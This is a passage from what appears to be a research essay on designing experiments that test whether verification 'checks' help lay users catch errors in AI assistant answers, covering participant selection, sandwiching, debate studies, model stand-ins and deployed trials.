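A trial on lay users needs questions that participants couldn't have answered themselves. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) first tried out 30 two-choice questions on students, who got 47 percent right, about the same as guessing. But scores on individual questions ranged from 19 to 88 percent. Researchers testing checks should drop the questions that most people get right. They should also be careful with questions that most people get wrong, because people with a firm misconception will reject the right answer.

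Some participants may know too much about the subject to count as non-experts. In the 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, one person in each of the two groups of five scored 84 or 89 percent without help, while the others averaged 57 and 49 percent. The researchers left these two people out of the results, and acknowledge that this makes it harder to see cases where the model doesn't help. Testing subject knowledge before assigning people to groups is safer.

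Trials should include people with low numeracy, because many lay users have trouble with numbers. A trial that excluded them would show only that checks help people who are good at arithmetic. The more numerate students were more likely to doubt the faulty calculator. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, found only a weak correlation (0.25) between numeracy and accuracy when people questioned a language model about law, medicine and grammar, but those questions involved little calculation. Researchers should measure numeracy at the start, balance it across the groups, and report whether the check helps people with low scores.

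Time limits can also distort the comparison. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) describes an experiment in which people had ten minutes to review each court case, and the website marked any requirement they hadn't finished as satisfied. Under this rule, a group that had to complete checks would seem to accept more errors just because it had more to do. A trial of checks should give people plenty of time, record how long they take, and count unfinished judgments separately.

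Researchers often exclude participants who answer very quickly. Recchia and colleagues, for example, replaced people who averaged less than two minutes per question. This removes careless responses, but in a trial of checks it would also remove people who skip the checks, and the trial has to measure their behaviour too. Separate attention questions are a better way to identify careless participants.

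### Whether people use the checks

Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 people in the United States, many of whom said they check AI output, for example against other online sources. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a qualitative study, a quarter of the participants said they chose which answers to check by how serious the consequences of a mistake might be. One participant checked only when an answer seemed wrong or unclear, which would miss errors C and D. A trial can record what people do instead of relying on their own accounts, as these studies did.

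Making everyone complete the check shows whether it works when people use it. A second version of the trial can put the check behind a button to show whether people choose to use it. If the check raises the catch rate from 50 to 80 percent among those who complete it, but only a third do, the rate for the whole group is 60 percent. Researchers should compare whole groups, because people who choose to press the button may already be more careful.

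Blanchard and colleagues recommend measuring three things separately: whether people doubt an answer, whether they check it, and whether the result changes their decision. Nearly all the studies they reviewed measured reliance, but few measured the steps before it. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's assessments of teaching videos and caught 44 percent of the errors planted in some of the assessments, with 10 percent false alarms. But they often noticed an error without acting on it, revising their own ratings only 21 percent of the time when the AI was wrong, compared with 17 percent when it was right. A trial of checks should therefore end each question with a decision that carries a penalty for getting it wrong, which also gives participants a reason to check.

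### Sandwiching

Testing whether checks help non-experts requires someone who knows which answers are right. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed an experimental design called *sandwiching*, which Bowman and colleagues adopted. The model knows more about the task than the non-experts but is less reliable than the experts. The non-experts work with the model without the experts' help, and the experts score the outcome afterwards.

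Bowman and colleagues used an answer key in place of experts and showed participants the right answer after each question, feedback that lay users don't get. On the exam questions, people working with the model scored 75 percent, compared with an estimated 90 percent for experts. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) measures success by the gap that remains between non-experts and experts, and a trial of checks could measure the same gap. If lay users catch 50 percent of errors alone and 65 percent with a check, while experts catch 90 percent, the check closes 15 points of the 40-point gap.

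Recchia and colleagues give a less encouraging explanation of why people in that experiment did better than the model alone. They reanalysed the data and found that people did worse on the exam questions when they exchanged more than one round of messages with the model. This suggests that some of the benefit came from people answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answers to the rest. That strategy doesn't involve detecting errors, and it can't help people who know none of the answers.

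They then ran their own experiment with 192 people, who questioned a GPT-3.5 model about four problems each. The model's initial answer was right for three of the four, so anyone who accepted every answer would have scored 75 percent. Participants scored 71 percent. First reading arguments for both possible answers helped people when the model was wrong, but didn't significantly improve accuracy overall. The model is old, but the comparison with accepting every answer is useful for any trial, because a check that catches some errors may still leave people with fewer right answers than they would have had without it.

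In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements about an unfamiliar technology, and a non-expert chose between the statements. People's accuracy rose from 41.3 percent before the debate to 57.6 percent after it, which isn't far above the 50 percent expected from guessing. Accuracy didn't improve when a single copy argued for one statement. Seeing the opposing case apparently gave people something to test each argument against.

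The medical study by Bean and colleagues had a similar structure, with doctors agreeing on the correct answers in advance. People in its control group could use whatever methods they normally would at home, mostly web searches or their own knowledge. Their odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of people given a chatbot. A trial of checks could add such a group, because people given an AI answer with a check may do better than people given the answer alone but still do worse than people without AI.

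### When a model can stand in for lay readers

Before a trial, designers can easily use a language model to confirm that a check's arithmetic works, that some wrong answers fail it, and that its instructions make sense without the solution. Using a model to predict how many errors lay users will catch is much harder. Zhu and colleagues found moderate agreement between models and students, but those students were good at mathematics.

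Testing on models instead of people can also lead researchers to reject something that works for people. Debate helped people in the experiments, but it mostly didn't help the weaker models that Carro and colleagues used as judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85 to 90 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85 to 79 percent, possibly by chance. These models started out far more accurate than the people, so they had less to gain. A developer might have abandoned debate after testing it only on Claude Sonnet 4.

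A model can reasonably stand in for lay users once researchers have tested both on the same answers and found similar catch and false alarm rates for each type of error. Researchers can then use it to help choose between small variations, such as two wordings of a size check. They have to repeat the comparison for each new subject or kind of check, because a model that misses the same arithmetic slips as lay users may still catch a wrong heat capacity for ice that they would miss.

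### Testing in a deployed assistant

People in an experiment know that some answers will be wrong. Someone using a good assistant at home may see a hundred right answers before a wrong one, and may have stopped reading the checks by then. To measure this, a company could randomly assign consenting users to see answers with or without checks for several months, and record how often those shown checks complete them.

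Such a test must be large if errors are rare. If 2 percent of answers are wrong, each group needs about 14,500 answers to yield 289 wrong ones, and experts would have to grade them all to find the errors. The company could reduce this work by using questions whose answers a program can verify. It could also plant errors, much as the labelling platform mixes in images with known answers, but only in answers to users who have agreed to this. It should correct each planted error immediately and plant none in answers about health, law or money.

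The effect of a check may change as people get used to it. When Jain and colleagues repeated their experiment after the raters had gained practice, accuracy without AI help on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1 to 82.7 percent. On the sentences where the fact-checker was least confident, its evidence no longer improved accuracy significantly, and a version that included its verdict and confidence now made people less accurate. Those raters had practised by judging thousands of sentences between them, whereas users of an assistant mostly get used to accepting answers. In *The Decision to Verify*, people who were more familiar with chatbots were less accurate when the chatbot's first answer was wrong. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that regular users may be less alert to errors than the newcomers in a short trial.

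The company's records would show whether someone opened a check or asked a follow-up question, but not whether they used a wrong answer. Researchers could ask a random sample of users a few days later what they did with particular answers. They could compare the share of wrong answers people acted on with the share of right answers they abandoned, both in the first week and after several months.
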